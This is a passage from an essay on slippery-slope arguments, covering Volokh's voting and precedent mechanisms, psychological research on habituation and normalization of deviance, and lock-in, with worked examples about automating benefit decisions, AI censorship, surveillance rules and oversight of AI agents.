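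Enforcement-need slippery slopes depend on people who dislike a law but dislike seeing it flouted even more. Suppose marijuana is legal and any change needs 55 per cent of the vote. In Volokh's invented figures, a strictly enforced ban gets only 50 per cent, but a lightly enforced one gets 60 per cent and passes. People then ignore the ban. A fifth of the voters, who never wanted the ban, now back strict enforcement because they think contempt for the law is worse than a slightly unwise law, and strict enforcement passes with 60 per cent. A vote to legalize marijuana again would get only 50 per cent and fail.

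Concern for equal treatment can change votes in the same way. His example is a state that pays only for public schools and is considering vouchers for private ones. Some voters oppose all vouchers but would think it unfair to exclude religious schools if secular private schools got them. The state may therefore adopt vouchers for secular private schools and then extend them to religious ones, even if it would have rejected vouchers for all private schools at the start.

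Sometimes a middle position is too difficult to administer. The US Supreme Court excludes obscene material from free speech protection, so judges have to decide what is obscene. According to Volokh, the Court once came within one vote of abolishing this exception, partly because the test was so hard to apply. Abolishing it would have reduced restrictions on speech, but all of these mechanisms can lead to either more or fewer restrictions.

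### An invented vote on AI in public offices

Suppose that a town is deciding how to handle applications for housing benefit. Officials now decide every case without AI (0). The town could let an AI system draft each decision and have an official sign it (A), or let the system decide alone (B). The voters fall into three groups:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Reason |
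|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | B | A | 0 | They want faster decisions. |
| 25% | A | 0 | B | They want help for officials, but a person must be responsible. |
| 40% | 0 | B | A | They distrust AI, but think that paying officials to sign whatever it drafts is a waste. |

In a vote between 0 (no AI) and A (AI with officials' signatures), A wins by 60 to 40. A councillor later proposes dropping the signatures (B, full automation), and B beats A by 75 to 25. Most of the votes for B come from the 40 per cent who opposed AI altogether, although nobody has changed their mind. In a direct vote between 0 and B, the town would have kept its officials by 65 to 35.

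The slide from A to B depends on that 40 per cent. If they ranked A above B, A would win the second vote by 65 to 35 and the town would stop there. B needs more than 15 of their 40 percentage points to win. Someone who likes A but fears B should therefore ask how many of A's current opponents would prefer B once A is in place, not just how popular B is now.

The example is not yet a complete slope, because the 65 per cent who prefer 0 to B could vote to return the town to 0. The town could then adopt A again and repeat the cycle indefinitely. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century, in which majorities prefer A to 0, B to A, and 0 to B. In Volokh's examples, the city's earlier purchase of the cameras or a rule that any change needs 55 per cent of the vote prevents the return.

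A 55 per cent rule would not keep the town at B, since 65 per cent want to return to 0. A two-thirds rule would, but it would also have blocked A, which got only 60 per cent. For the town to get stuck at B, something has to change in the meantime. It might dismiss its benefits officials, so that returning to 0 meant hiring and training new ones. If that led more than 15 per cent of all voters to switch their preference from 0 to B, B would win by a simple majority. Under the 55 per cent rule, a switch by just over 10 per cent would be enough to keep B.

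### Minds, habits and power

In the remaining mechanisms, A changes what people think, what they notice or who has influence. Many people have no settled view on whether the drug peyote is dangerous, but they know it is illegal and reasonably guess that Congress had grounds for banning it. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. People treat a law's existence as evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound, which makes them more willing to accept another law based on the same reasoning.

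His main example concerns privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. The Court reasoned in part that customers knew telephone companies kept such records, because they saw long-distance numbers on their bills. In 2001, when Congress considered whether the government could track the email addresses and websites people used, nearly everyone on both sides accepted the earlier decision as correct and argued only about how closely this tracking resembled recording phone numbers. The point about telephone bills, which did not apply to the internet, was no longer part of the debate.

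Volokh conjectures that this mechanism is strongest where people have no firm opinions, where they trust the legal system, and where a subject seems to need experts. AI policy plausibly meets the first and last conditions. He adds that people may credit a law with an improvement it didn't cause, such as a fall in crime that was already under way, and then ask for similar laws. In experiments, people also tend to prefer an option once it looks like a compromise between two others.

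A series of small changes can add up without persuading anyone. Volokh imagines a proposal to ban .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters don't care, so they follow politicians or newspapers they generally trust, or leave the matter to the few who care intensely. Anyone who objects strongly looks like a fanatic. Voters respond to the next small ban in the same way, and by then reporters have lost interest. Voters who would have fought one large ban may accept the same result through ten small ones.

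One policy decision can also change the size of the groups that will vote on the next. Volokh supposes that half the public own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25. The ban would lose by 52.5 to 47.5. The state then requires expensive safety classes for new buyers, and over time the share of owners falls to 40 per cent. The ban would now win by 53 to 47, although opinion within each group has not changed.

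Momentum depends on how strong a movement looks. Legislators don't know how many votes they would lose by opposing a lobby, so they judge by its recent record. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill in 1991, Congressman Charles Schumer announced that the gun lobby's hold on Congress was broken. Some legislators who had feared the lobby then had reason to fear it less, even if its support had not changed.

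Volokh makes up his percentages to show that a slide is possible, and says that his analysis "cries out for empirical research". His list is most useful for ruling out explanations. He considers six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible: cheaper searches and the new legal power to search. He thinks a critic who relied on momentum or changed attitudes to predict confiscation would have a weak case.

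### Precedent and the theories behind rules

Judges, unlike voters, are supposed to follow earlier decisions, so one ruling can make the next more likely. Frederick Schauer's 1985 article *Slippery Slopes*, which concentrates on judicial reasoning, supplied two terms for A and B that legal writers still use. According to Mayo's *The Role of Slippery Slope Arguments* (1992), Schauer calls A the "instant case", a tolerable solution to the current problem, and B the "danger case", an intolerable result in a case that has not yet arisen.

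The simplest argument from precedent is that a court's reason for one decision will also cover the next. If the Supreme Court allowed a ban on racist insults because insults add little to political debate, a lower court might have to allow bans on profanity or flag burning too. But the Court could give the narrower reason that only bigoted insults have so little value. Rick Hills, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*, thinks judges can always limit a precedent this way. He says there are plenty of "conceptual ledges" for anyone who bothers to look for a fine enough distinction.

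Later judges may not accept the distinction. Schauer compares rule-makers to smokers who are trying to quit and keep no cigarettes in the house, because they know they will sometimes be unable to apply a distinction they understand perfectly well now. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, LaFollette warns that a good answer to the logical argument, such as drawing a line, may leave the psychological, political and judicial pressures in place.

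Volokh shows how a court of nine could come to allow bans on all insults without any change in its members. Four justices want to allow such bans. The other five would rather protect all insults than allow bans on all of them, but they disagree about a ban on bigoted insults alone. Some of the five like that option best, while the others think it the worst because it singles out some insults by their viewpoint. A proposal to allow all bans at once loses by five votes to four. The narrow ban passes, because the four vote for it along with those who like it best. When someone later proposes extending it to all insults, the four vote for that too, along with the justices who object to the distinction. The town's voters could return to protecting all insults, but the court would need all five votes to do so, and the attempt would fail if even one of them felt bound by precedent.

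Rizzo and Whitman examine the theories that justify rules. A rule links a kind of situation to an action, and it has to ignore nearly everything about the situation. For example, a rule might make the driver behind liable whenever one car runs into the back of another. It considers who was behind and ignores the colour of the cars, the hour and the number of passengers. The theory that justifies this choice may be that the law should prevent accidents cheaply, and that the driver behind is better placed to do so. Anyone who accepts the theory has a reason to adopt other rules that follow from it.

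The justification for a policy determines which later cases count as similar. An orange resembles a banana because both are fruit, and a banana resembles a cigar because of its shape, but an orange doesn't resemble a cigar. Consider a law that forbids AI developers to let their models explain how to make nerve gas. False claims about vaccines are a similar case if the law is meant to protect the public from harmful statements, but not if it is meant to keep a few very dangerous abilities out of criminals' hands. Two laws with identical wording could therefore make different later restrictions more likely.

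Rizzo and Whitman also describe a slippery slope that takes more than one person to go down. In their example, a government caps the retail price of milk, so farmers produce less of it. Consumers who can't find milk then vote to control the prices of what farmers buy, such as cows. Each voter responds sensibly to a shortage that the first policy caused.

### The price of refusing A

In the vote on housing benefit, if the 25 per cent who like A best can see what will happen next, they vote against it. A then loses by 65 to 35 and the town keeps 0, even though 60 per cent of the voters, including that 25 per cent, prefer A to 0. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases like this, where a good compromise fails because some of its supporters fear what others will do with it.

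The supporters of B like 0 least, so they would gladly promise to stop at A. But once A was in place, they would have a strong reason to break the promise. Even if they kept it, a councillor from the anti-AI group could propose B, so the promise would be worth something only if it bound everybody.

Volokh's main remedy is a constitutional limit. If the town's charter forbade benefit decisions without an official's signature, the 25 per cent could safely vote for A, which would then win by 60 to 40. The supporters of B should accept the limit if it is the only way to get A. For the same reason, Volokh thinks a right to own guns might help people who want modest gun control, because it would reassure owners that registration would not lead to confiscation. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *D.C. v. Heller* that confiscation was unconstitutional, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*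 points out that the vote was five to four and the Court might later overrule itself. A right can also start its own slippery slope if judges and voters come to admire it so much that they reject the modest measure as well.

Courts can make compromises safer by not insisting that laws be perfectly consistent. The Vermont legislature had allowed same-sex couples to adopt children but not to marry. In *Baker v. State*, the state's supreme court cited the adoption law when it ruled that same-sex couples must have all or most of the rights of married couples. Many people think the result was right, but legislators who expect courts to reason this way may refuse a first step they would otherwise take.

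A proposal can also combine something for each side, such as a new gun control with the repeal of an old one. Both sides then win and lose something, so neither gains momentum. This would not help if A lowers the cost of B, where the better remedy is to make B expensive. Volokh suggests that the city could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. Opponents of B can also insist on a fair method of evaluating A while A still needs their votes to pass. The town might agree in advance that auditors will examine a sample of AI drafts and publish how often officials corrected them, so that nobody could later claim success merely because complaints had fallen.

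Volokh defends two rules of thumb for people who are less interested in compromise. They can oppose even small changes in an area they care about unless the benefits are large. Or they can follow what he calls the ad hominem heuristic and oppose modest proposals from groups that openly want to go further. Both are reasonable for busy voters who can't investigate every bill, but each makes the inefficiency worse, and Volokh admits that the second can coarsen debate.

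Rizzo and Whitman distinguish a slippery-slope argument from a slippery-slope event, the slide itself. If enough people believe the argument, they reject the first policy and the slide never happens. The absence of a slide is therefore poor evidence that a warning was wrong, unless the first policy was adopted.

### Slopes from AI rules to censorship

The same mechanisms apply when the first step is a limit on AI. Discussing limits on what AI systems may say, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes in *Why AI Will Save the World* that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability." He argues that once there is a framework for suppressing even the worst material, government agencies and activist groups will demand more and more suppression, until a small elite decides what AI may say to everyone. His evidence comes from about a decade of pressure on social media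 companies.

Andreessen names the first step, the feared outcome and some of the people who would push for it, which is more than many slippery-slope arguments do. He doesn't say why their demands would succeed, but Volokh's mechanisms could help explain it. A developer that has trained its model to refuse one topic already has the staff and methods to add another, so the next restriction takes less work. If the developer protects one religious group from insults, others can fairly ask for the same. The people who run the restrictions depend on them for their jobs and may lobby for wider ones.

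Andreessen's claim of "inevitability" is much harder to defend, and it would weaken his conclusion even if it were true. He accepts that every platform will have some restrictions, because nearly every society forbids material such as child pornography and incitement to violence. Fortune (2023) pointed out this concession at the time, and noted that he gave no specific example of censorship going too far in AI. If some limits are bound to exist and any limit inevitably leads to general censorship, then general censorship will happen whatever people decide about the next limit, so the danger of it is no reason to refuse that limit. To oppose a particular rule, he needs to argue that it makes general censorship more likely than the existing rules already do. The restrictions he accepts are also evidence against inevitability, since many countries have banned child pornography for decades without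 moving to general censorship. The pressure on social media can ease, too. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was ending its US fact-checking programme and relaxing some of its speech rules.

Andreessen asks people who fear that AI will kill everyone what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was near. These are also good questions to ask about his own warning that the cycle of censorship can "run apparently forever", since he doesn't say what would count against it. A testable version might predict that, within five years, developers who accept a legal ban on bomb-making instructions will also refuse many more lawful political questions than developers who are not subject to the ban. Researchers could check that by putting the same questions to both sets of models every year.

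A summary of a later interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, reports that he called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship. This claim is about how bad B would be. It could justify refusing a rule that added only a small chance of B, but only if refusing the rule had no comparable danger. Warnings of catastrophe from AI face the same difficulty.

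Much of Andreessen's essay is about the motives of people who support regulation. He divides them into "Baptists", who sincerely fear AI, and "Bootleggers", who would profit from rules that keep competitors out, as smugglers profited from Prohibition. Volokh's ad hominem heuristic gives some support to this focus on motives, since it is sensible to be wary of a modest rule from someone who openly wants a ban. But the heuristic applies only to people who want the later policy, B. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, objects that the people who worry about AI are mostly not the people who want speech codes. If he is right, a safety researcher's support for testing models is not evidence that the researcher plans to police opinions.

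Andreessen describes a second slope, from regulation to a cartel of large firms, driven by the "bootleggers" who would profit from it. He does give a precedent for this one. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew much larger. Political power is a plausible mechanism, because large firms can afford to influence rules that small ones can barely afford to follow. But to show that the Act caused the banks' growth, one would have to know how much they would have grown without it.

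### Slopes from AI rules to surveillance

Whether safety rules would lead to surveillance depends on the rule. Suppose a law requires developers to keep every user's conversations for a year, so that investigators can trace anyone who asks for help with a biological weapon (A). The critic fears that police will eventually search ordinary people's conversations whenever they like (B). This is close to Volokh's camera example, because the expensive part of B, collecting and storing the conversations, is already done. The law might also make the searches easier to defend in court. The Court reasoned in *Smith v. Maryland*, in part, that people can't expect privacy for information they voluntarily give to a company, and a government could make the same argument about conversations with a chatbot. A defender of privacy could reply that the Court also relied on how little a list of telephone numbers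 reveals, whereas a conversation may reveal much more.

The argument is weaker if developers already keep such records for their own purposes, since the law would then add little to what the police could demand. Lawmakers could also easily make B harder to carry out by requiring developers to keep only the conversations that their safety systems had flagged, delete them after thirty days and hand them over only on a judge's order. Someone who still objected would have to explain how the government would get from that law to having access to everyone's conversations.

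A law that only required developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release would produce information about models but not about users, so it would not make surveillance cheaper. A critic could still warn that the agency in charge would want more staff and powers, but that is an argument about how agencies grow, and it needs evidence that this agency would seek powers over users. The claim that safety rules lead to surveillance is therefore too general to accept or reject.

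Warnings about deployment have to meet the same standard, and several rely on the same mechanisms. Volokh gives the example of legal marijuana sales, which would create a large industry that could use its employees, money and friends in the legislature to get advertising legalised too. An AI industry that sells to hospitals and benefits offices could likewise lobby against the requirement for human signatures. Andreessen's readers can't consistently believe that agencies will always push past the first limit while trusting companies to stay within the first permission, and the reverse is just as inconsistent. In both cases it matters who would gain from the next step, how much easier the first step would make it, and whether anyone could stop it.

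Volokh notes that blocking a modest measure can make a drastic one more likely if it angers a public that thinks something must be done. Suppose a legislature rejects a testing requirement for fear of censorship, and an untested model then helps someone poison a water supply. Voters who would have been satisfied with testing may demand that the government license every developer and read every conversation. Opponents of the testing law would have to weigh that risk against the chance that the testing agency would one day seek the same powers.

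## How people come to accept what they once refused

Many of the mechanisms on Volokh's list would work even if nobody's opinion of B changed. On a psychological slope, by contrast, people no longer object to B by the time they reach it, or don't notice that they have reached it. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whose view Jefferson reports in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, finds this kind of prediction odd. He asks why, if we can see now that A is acceptable and B is not, we should expect to lose that ability.

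Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for why people come to accept what they once refused. Someone who agrees to a small request may find it harder to refuse a larger one. People may miss a change because it happens slowly. Newcomers may assume that a changed situation is normal. A decision about one case can move the boundary of a whole category. People often call all of these habituation, but they have different causes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

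### Small requests and large ones

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique, making a small request first to get agreement to a larger one. In one, they telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards and listing every household product. About 22 per cent of the women who received only this request agreed, compared with about 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier.

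In one experiment, a researcher asked residents to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17 per cent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those whom a different person had asked, two weeks before, to display a small sign about safe driving. Even an earlier request to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to nearly half.

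The usual explanation for the foot-in-the-door effect comes from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who argued that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. A resident who has put up a small sign concludes that she is the sort of person who supports such campaigns, and so is more likely to agree when somebody asks for more. The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski writes that hundreds of experiments have followed, and that those testing Bem's explanation have generally found the effect and given the explanation indirect support. However, Gamian-Wilk's *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique* reviews data suggesting that there are two foot-in-the-door strategies, which work in different ways.

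The effect is also much smaller than it first appeared. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2019) note that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, tend to find weak effects, and that nobody has since found one as large as Freedman and Fraser's. They repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

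A department head who lets an AI system draft letters might start to see herself as someone who embraces AI, and so agree more readily to the next proposal. The evidence suggests that this would change her decision only occasionally. The effect would also end if she left, because her successor would not have made the earlier decision.

### Changes too slow to notice

People who watch others at work may let standards slip because no single change is large enough to catch their attention. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, imagine an accountant who audits the same company every year. She would probably refuse to sign its accounts if the company suddenly broke the law in the fourth year, but she might sign if it had stretched the rules a little further each year.

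In one experiment, 76 people saw a series of photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with somebody's estimate of the amount. They could reject an estimate or approve it by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. Half of them saw ten accurate estimates and then a jump to about $14. The others saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent.

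The approvers had a reason to be lenient, because they earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved, or 56 cents for one of $14. They also had a 10 per cent chance of a check that would cost them $5, so approving a $14 estimate they knew to be false gained them about 6 cents on average. In a second study, Gino and Bazerman asked 74 people to go through the same process and then make their own estimates of the money, which were paid only if they were within 10 per cent of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so the gradual group seem to have partly believed the inflated figures.

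But they also had worse information. Apart from three practice jars, they saw only one accurate estimate before the inflation began, while the abrupt group saw ten. In those circumstances, someone with sound judgement and firm principles could have estimated too high.

The larger problem is that the result reportedly failed to replicate. Max Bazerman, a co-author, wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. The approval rates are therefore not reliable evidence of a slope.

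There is better support for the idea that people overlook gradual visual changes. Gino and Bazerman cite research by the psychologist Daniel Simons showing that people often miss gradual changes to a picture in front of them. In their own experiments, they tried to extend this finding to misconduct, but those results failed to replicate.

Experiments on whether minor misconduct leads to worse misconduct have produced conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes research in which people whose opportunities to cheat started small and grew cheated at double the rate of others. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four studies in which participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they got the chance straight away than when they had already engaged in minor corruption. Real organisations may differ, because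 an official might be offered a large bribe only after accepting a small one. Still, critics can't simply assume that a gradual route to a bad outcome is more dangerous than a sudden one.

### What newcomers take for normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists, he argued, takes the fish stocks at the start of its careers as the baseline and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation begins work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. A species can gradually disappear without any scientist recording an alarming loss.

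This mechanism is the simplest answer to den Hartogh's question. The people who could compare B with the starting point retire, and their successors have only known something close to B, so B can become accepted without anyone forgetting anything, changing their values or failing to see a difference.

The evidence that people's sense of what is normal changes between generations comes mainly from comparing what those generations remember. Some old fishers of the Gulf grouper, a large fish that has become scarce, had caught up to 25 times as many on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large species had ever been common. Old fishers have had more days on which to make a large catch, and people may exaggerate past catches. But these factors seem unlikely to account for a 25-fold difference, and they don't explain why the young fishers knew so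 little about the past.

Baselines may shift much faster in a firm than in a fishery. If a fifth of a firm's staff leave every year, about two-thirds of those who saw an AI agent's first permissions will have gone after five years. Their replacements may never have reviewed an agent's work before it went out, and they will compare any further permission with the ones they found when they arrived. The remedy is simpler than for the other effects, because the firm can write down how things used to work and why. Pauly wanted scientists to use old anecdotes about catches for the same purpose.

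### Categories that stretch and shrink

The boundaries of everyday categories depend partly on the examples people have seen. Corner and colleagues tested whether this could produce a slippery slope. They told 60 students about an invented dispute in Finland, where the government banned building houses on land it designated as Outstanding Natural Beauty for having an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 259 and 224 species had been designated, and areas with 149 and 114 had not. Some students read that another area, Location I, had 194 species, and others read that it had 218.

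Half of the students read that Location I had protected status and then decided whether Location X, with 179 species, should have it too. When Location I had 194 species, 11 of 15 students said yes. When it had 218, none of the 15 did. The other students rated a housing association's slippery-slope argument that protecting Location I would lead to the protection of Location X. They found it more convincing when Location I had 194 species than when it had 218, with average ratings of 4 and 2.6. The difference in species numbers between the two locations therefore affected both the first group's decisions and the second group's ratings.

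Each student saw only one version, so nobody in this experiment changed their mind. In a later version that Jefferson describes, people judged that an area did not deserve the status, and many changed their minds when they learned that a similar area had received it. In the 2011 paper that reports this work, Corner and colleagues also found that people rated slippery-slope arguments as stronger when the two ends of the slope were more alike.

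Jefferson doubts how far this carries over to moral decisions. Anyone can see that 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, but moral similarity has no such scale. Some opponents of same-sex marriage predicted that it would lead to marriage between people and animals. The step may look short to someone who finds both deeply unnatural, but most people see large differences between them and are unlikely to take it. A critic's own sense of what resembles a practice is therefore a poor guide to what other people will accept after it.

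People can also become stricter about where they draw a line. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues published experiments in which people judged hundreds of dots, one at a time, as blue or purple. After a while the researchers cut the share of blue dots from half to about 6 per cent. Participants then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers had warned them that blue dots would become rarer or had paid them to be consistent. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral ones as threatening. Participants who reviewed research proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones as unethical once clearly unethical ones became scarce.

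Outside the laboratory, the psychologist Nick Haslam has described "concept creep". Anderson et al. explain that one of his examples is "abuse", which once required physical contact but now includes emotional abuse and neglect. If these findings apply to AI, a firm's oversight team might start to treat minor failures as serious once serious ones become rare. The firm would then become stricter even as its other staff grew more relaxed. A critic who predicts that people will get used to AI systems has to explain why their standards will loosen rather than tighten.

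### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the organisational form of this problem "the normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle accident. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but in 1981, on the second shuttle flight, it did. They studied the damage, concluded that there was enough margin, and approved further flights. More damage followed, and each time they found reasons to accept it. In January 1986, *Challenger* launched in unusually cold weather, a joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

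Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way the engineers' own earlier decisions changed what counted as an acceptable flight. She argues that the people involved mostly followed their organisation's rules and did not think they were taking unacceptable risks. The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick describe a similar process in individuals, which they call the induction mechanism. People judge a new action by comparing it with past ones, so if the last one was acceptable, something slightly different seems acceptable too.

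Vaughan's evidence is a detailed study of one case, the *Challenger* launch decision, which she chose because it ended in disaster. Organisations accept many small anomalies that never cause harm, and these are rarely studied. As Jefferson says, it is easy with hindsight to show that a slide took place. To learn how often normalization leads to disaster, we would need to compare NASA with organisations that accepted similar anomalies safely. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after NASA had for years tolerated insulating foam breaking off and hitting the craft, suggests at least that *Challenger* was not a freak event.

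### Acceptance as learning

A defender of A can reply that people often have good reason to accept what they once refused. Someone who checks every email an AI agent writes for six months, finds nothing wrong and then stops checking has learned something about the agent. Douglas makes a similar point about values, arguing that future people's approval is some evidence in favour of B. Jefferson mentions smoking bans as a change that took many small steps, with people coming to accept them in more and more places.

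The same reply applies to the laboratory evidence for moving boundaries. The Finnish students didn't know the government's rule, so they could learn about it from each official decision. When an area with 194 species was protected and one with 149 was not, the cutoff had to be somewhere in between. The midpoint is about 172, which puts Location X just inside. When the protected area with the fewest species had 218, the midpoint was about 184, which puts Location X outside. Students who guessed the midpoint would have answered almost exactly as the real ones did. The real students may have been learning where officials drew the line without changing their minds about which land deserved protection.

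If experienced users of AI agents approve more actions than beginners, they may have good reasons to trust the agent, or they may have stopped paying attention. Three tests can help tell which.

**Does acceptance follow measured reliability?** At the costs in the earlier example of emails and contracts, it makes sense to stop checking emails if fewer than 1 in 40 are wrong, and contracts if fewer than 1 in 100,000 are. If an agent writes 120 emails in a row without a mistake, an error rate above 1 in 40 is unlikely, because an agent with that rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run. The same evidence for contracts would take a run of about 300,000. A few months without a mistake can therefore be enough to justify trusting the agent with emails, but far too little to justify trusting it with contracts. If the staff feel equally comfortable with both, their confidence probably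 comes from familiarity.

This test works only if someone looks for mistakes. Once reviewers stop reading the drafts, they will find no errors, however many there are, and a lack of complaints is a poor substitute for review. A firm can keep the measurement accurate by having someone carefully check a random sample of drafts.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, criticized how NASA had judged damage to the shuttle's O-rings. On one earlier flight, gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius. Officials said this left a safety factor of three, because a ring would not fail until the damage was three times as deep. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to burn at all. The damage showed that nobody understood what was happening, so the survival of earlier flights was weak evidence that the next one would survive.

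Someone who trusts an agent because of its record should trust it less when the record gets worse. A firm that expects one wrong email in a thousand should not bring back checks after the first. But if the error rate were still one in a thousand, a batch of a thousand emails would contain five or more wrong ones less than 1 per cent of the time, so a firm that finds five should start checking again. If it instead explains them away and raises the number it regards as normal, it repeats what NASA's engineers did when they came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings.

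If people stop accepting a risk after a disaster, this is weaker evidence of why they had accepted it than if they continue, because a disaster can shock people out of a habit as easily as it can change a reasoned judgement. NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years after *Challenger*, but this does not show that its earlier confidence had been well founded.

**Do fresh judges agree?** Bernard Williams borrowed an example of this test from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren sold paintings that experts accepted as Vermeers. His forgeries got worse over time, but experts compared each new one with a set of "Vermeers" that included his earlier fakes. When they compared the latest forgeries with only genuine Vermeers, they could easily see how bad the forgeries were.

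A firm can do something similar by describing its present arrangement to outsiders who did not live through the steps that led to it. They may be shocked because they know less than the staff do, so the firm should also give them the agent's error record. If they still object, the staff should have to explain what the outsiders are missing. It would be a bad sign if the staff could only answer that the firm has always worked this way, particularly if the arrangement is only eighteen months old.

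New employees and people at other firms are unsuitable judges, since the former may already have taken the current arrangement as their baseline and the latter may have gone through the same steps. What the firm shows the judges also matters, since the Finnish experiment suggests that those who see the agent's last ten permissions will find an eleventh more acceptable than those who see only the first. A firm that wants to run this test later therefore has to record, before taking A, what it would refuse at that point and why.

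## Increasing returns and when a choice becomes hard to reverse

Lock-in is a state in which changing course costs so much that an inferior or harmful arrangement persists. For example, a firm may learn from fresh judges that its use of AI has gone too far, but by then it may have let the old staff go and rebuilt its software around the system. Lock-in answers the automaton objection without assuming that anyone's judgement fails, because people can agree that B is bad and still find that leaving it costs more than staying.

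Economists study lock-in as part of path dependence, the idea that outcomes depend on the order of past events as well as the merits of the options.

### How early chance settles a market

The best-known model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. He set it out in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. People arrive one at a time, each needing a new machine, and choose between two technologies. They belong to two equally large groups with opposite tastes, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. With invented numbers, the payoffs might be:

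| | Technology 1 | Technology 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 10 + 0.5 for each past adopter | 8 + 0.5 for each past adopter |
| Second group | 8 + 0.5 for each past adopter | 10 + 0.5 for each past adopter |

A member of the first group who arrives before anyone else chooses technology 1, for a payoff of 10 instead of 8. But if three people have already adopted technology 1 and eight have adopted technology 2, she gets 11.5 from technology 1 and 12 from technology 2, so she chooses technology 2 despite her own preference. Members of the first group switch whenever technology 2 leads by more than four adopters, because each adopter adds 0.5 to the payoff and a lead of four offsets the difference of 2. The second group already preferred technology 2, so from then on every newcomer chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

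Until one technology leads by five, each newcomer is equally likely to choose either one, assuming that people who find the two equally good follow their group's taste. On average it takes 25 newcomers for one technology to get five ahead, and at the start both technologies are equally likely to do so first. If the first three people all come from the first group, which has a one in eight chance of happening, technology 1's chance of taking the whole market rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If past adopters added nothing to a technology's value, each group would keep choosing its favourite, and the market would split about evenly whatever order people arrived in.

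The point of no return here is exact, unlike the grey zone in Walton's scheme, but nobody in the market has any reason to notice it. The person who takes technology 1's lead from four to five is just buying the machine she likes better. Correcting the course also gets more expensive as the lead grows. The subsidy needed to win back a newcomer from the second group is a little over 0.5 when technology 1 leads by five, and more than 50 when it leads by 105.

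The winner in this example need not be worse than the loser, since half the people prefer each. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from one technology and 4 from the other, but the second technology improves faster and would be better for everyone if more than thirty people adopted it. Newcomers who compare only current payoffs keep choosing the first technology, so the second never gets enough adopters to become better.

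People in Arthur's model never change their first choice. The model therefore explains how newcomers end up with no real choice, but it doesn't include switching costs, which are what most people mean when they worry about lock-in to AI. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption level off.

### Where increasing returns come from

The political scientist Paul Pierson summarises Arthur's four sources of increasing returns in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). All four could affect the town that uses AI for housing benefit applications. Connecting the system to the town's records has a large fixed cost, but each use after that costs little. Officials learn how to get good drafts from it. Landlords and charities start to send information in the format it reads, which makes the format more useful to everyone.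 Economists call this a network or coordination effect. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge that connecting lines also use. People also act on what they expect. A trainee who thinks AI will soon decide every claim doesn't bother to learn benefits law, which makes her prediction more likely to come true.

These costs differ from money already spent. If the town paid £200,000 to connect the system, that is no reason to keep it, but having to pay another £200,000 to connect a replacement would be. Pierson avoids the term "sunk costs" because economists use it for spending that people should ignore.

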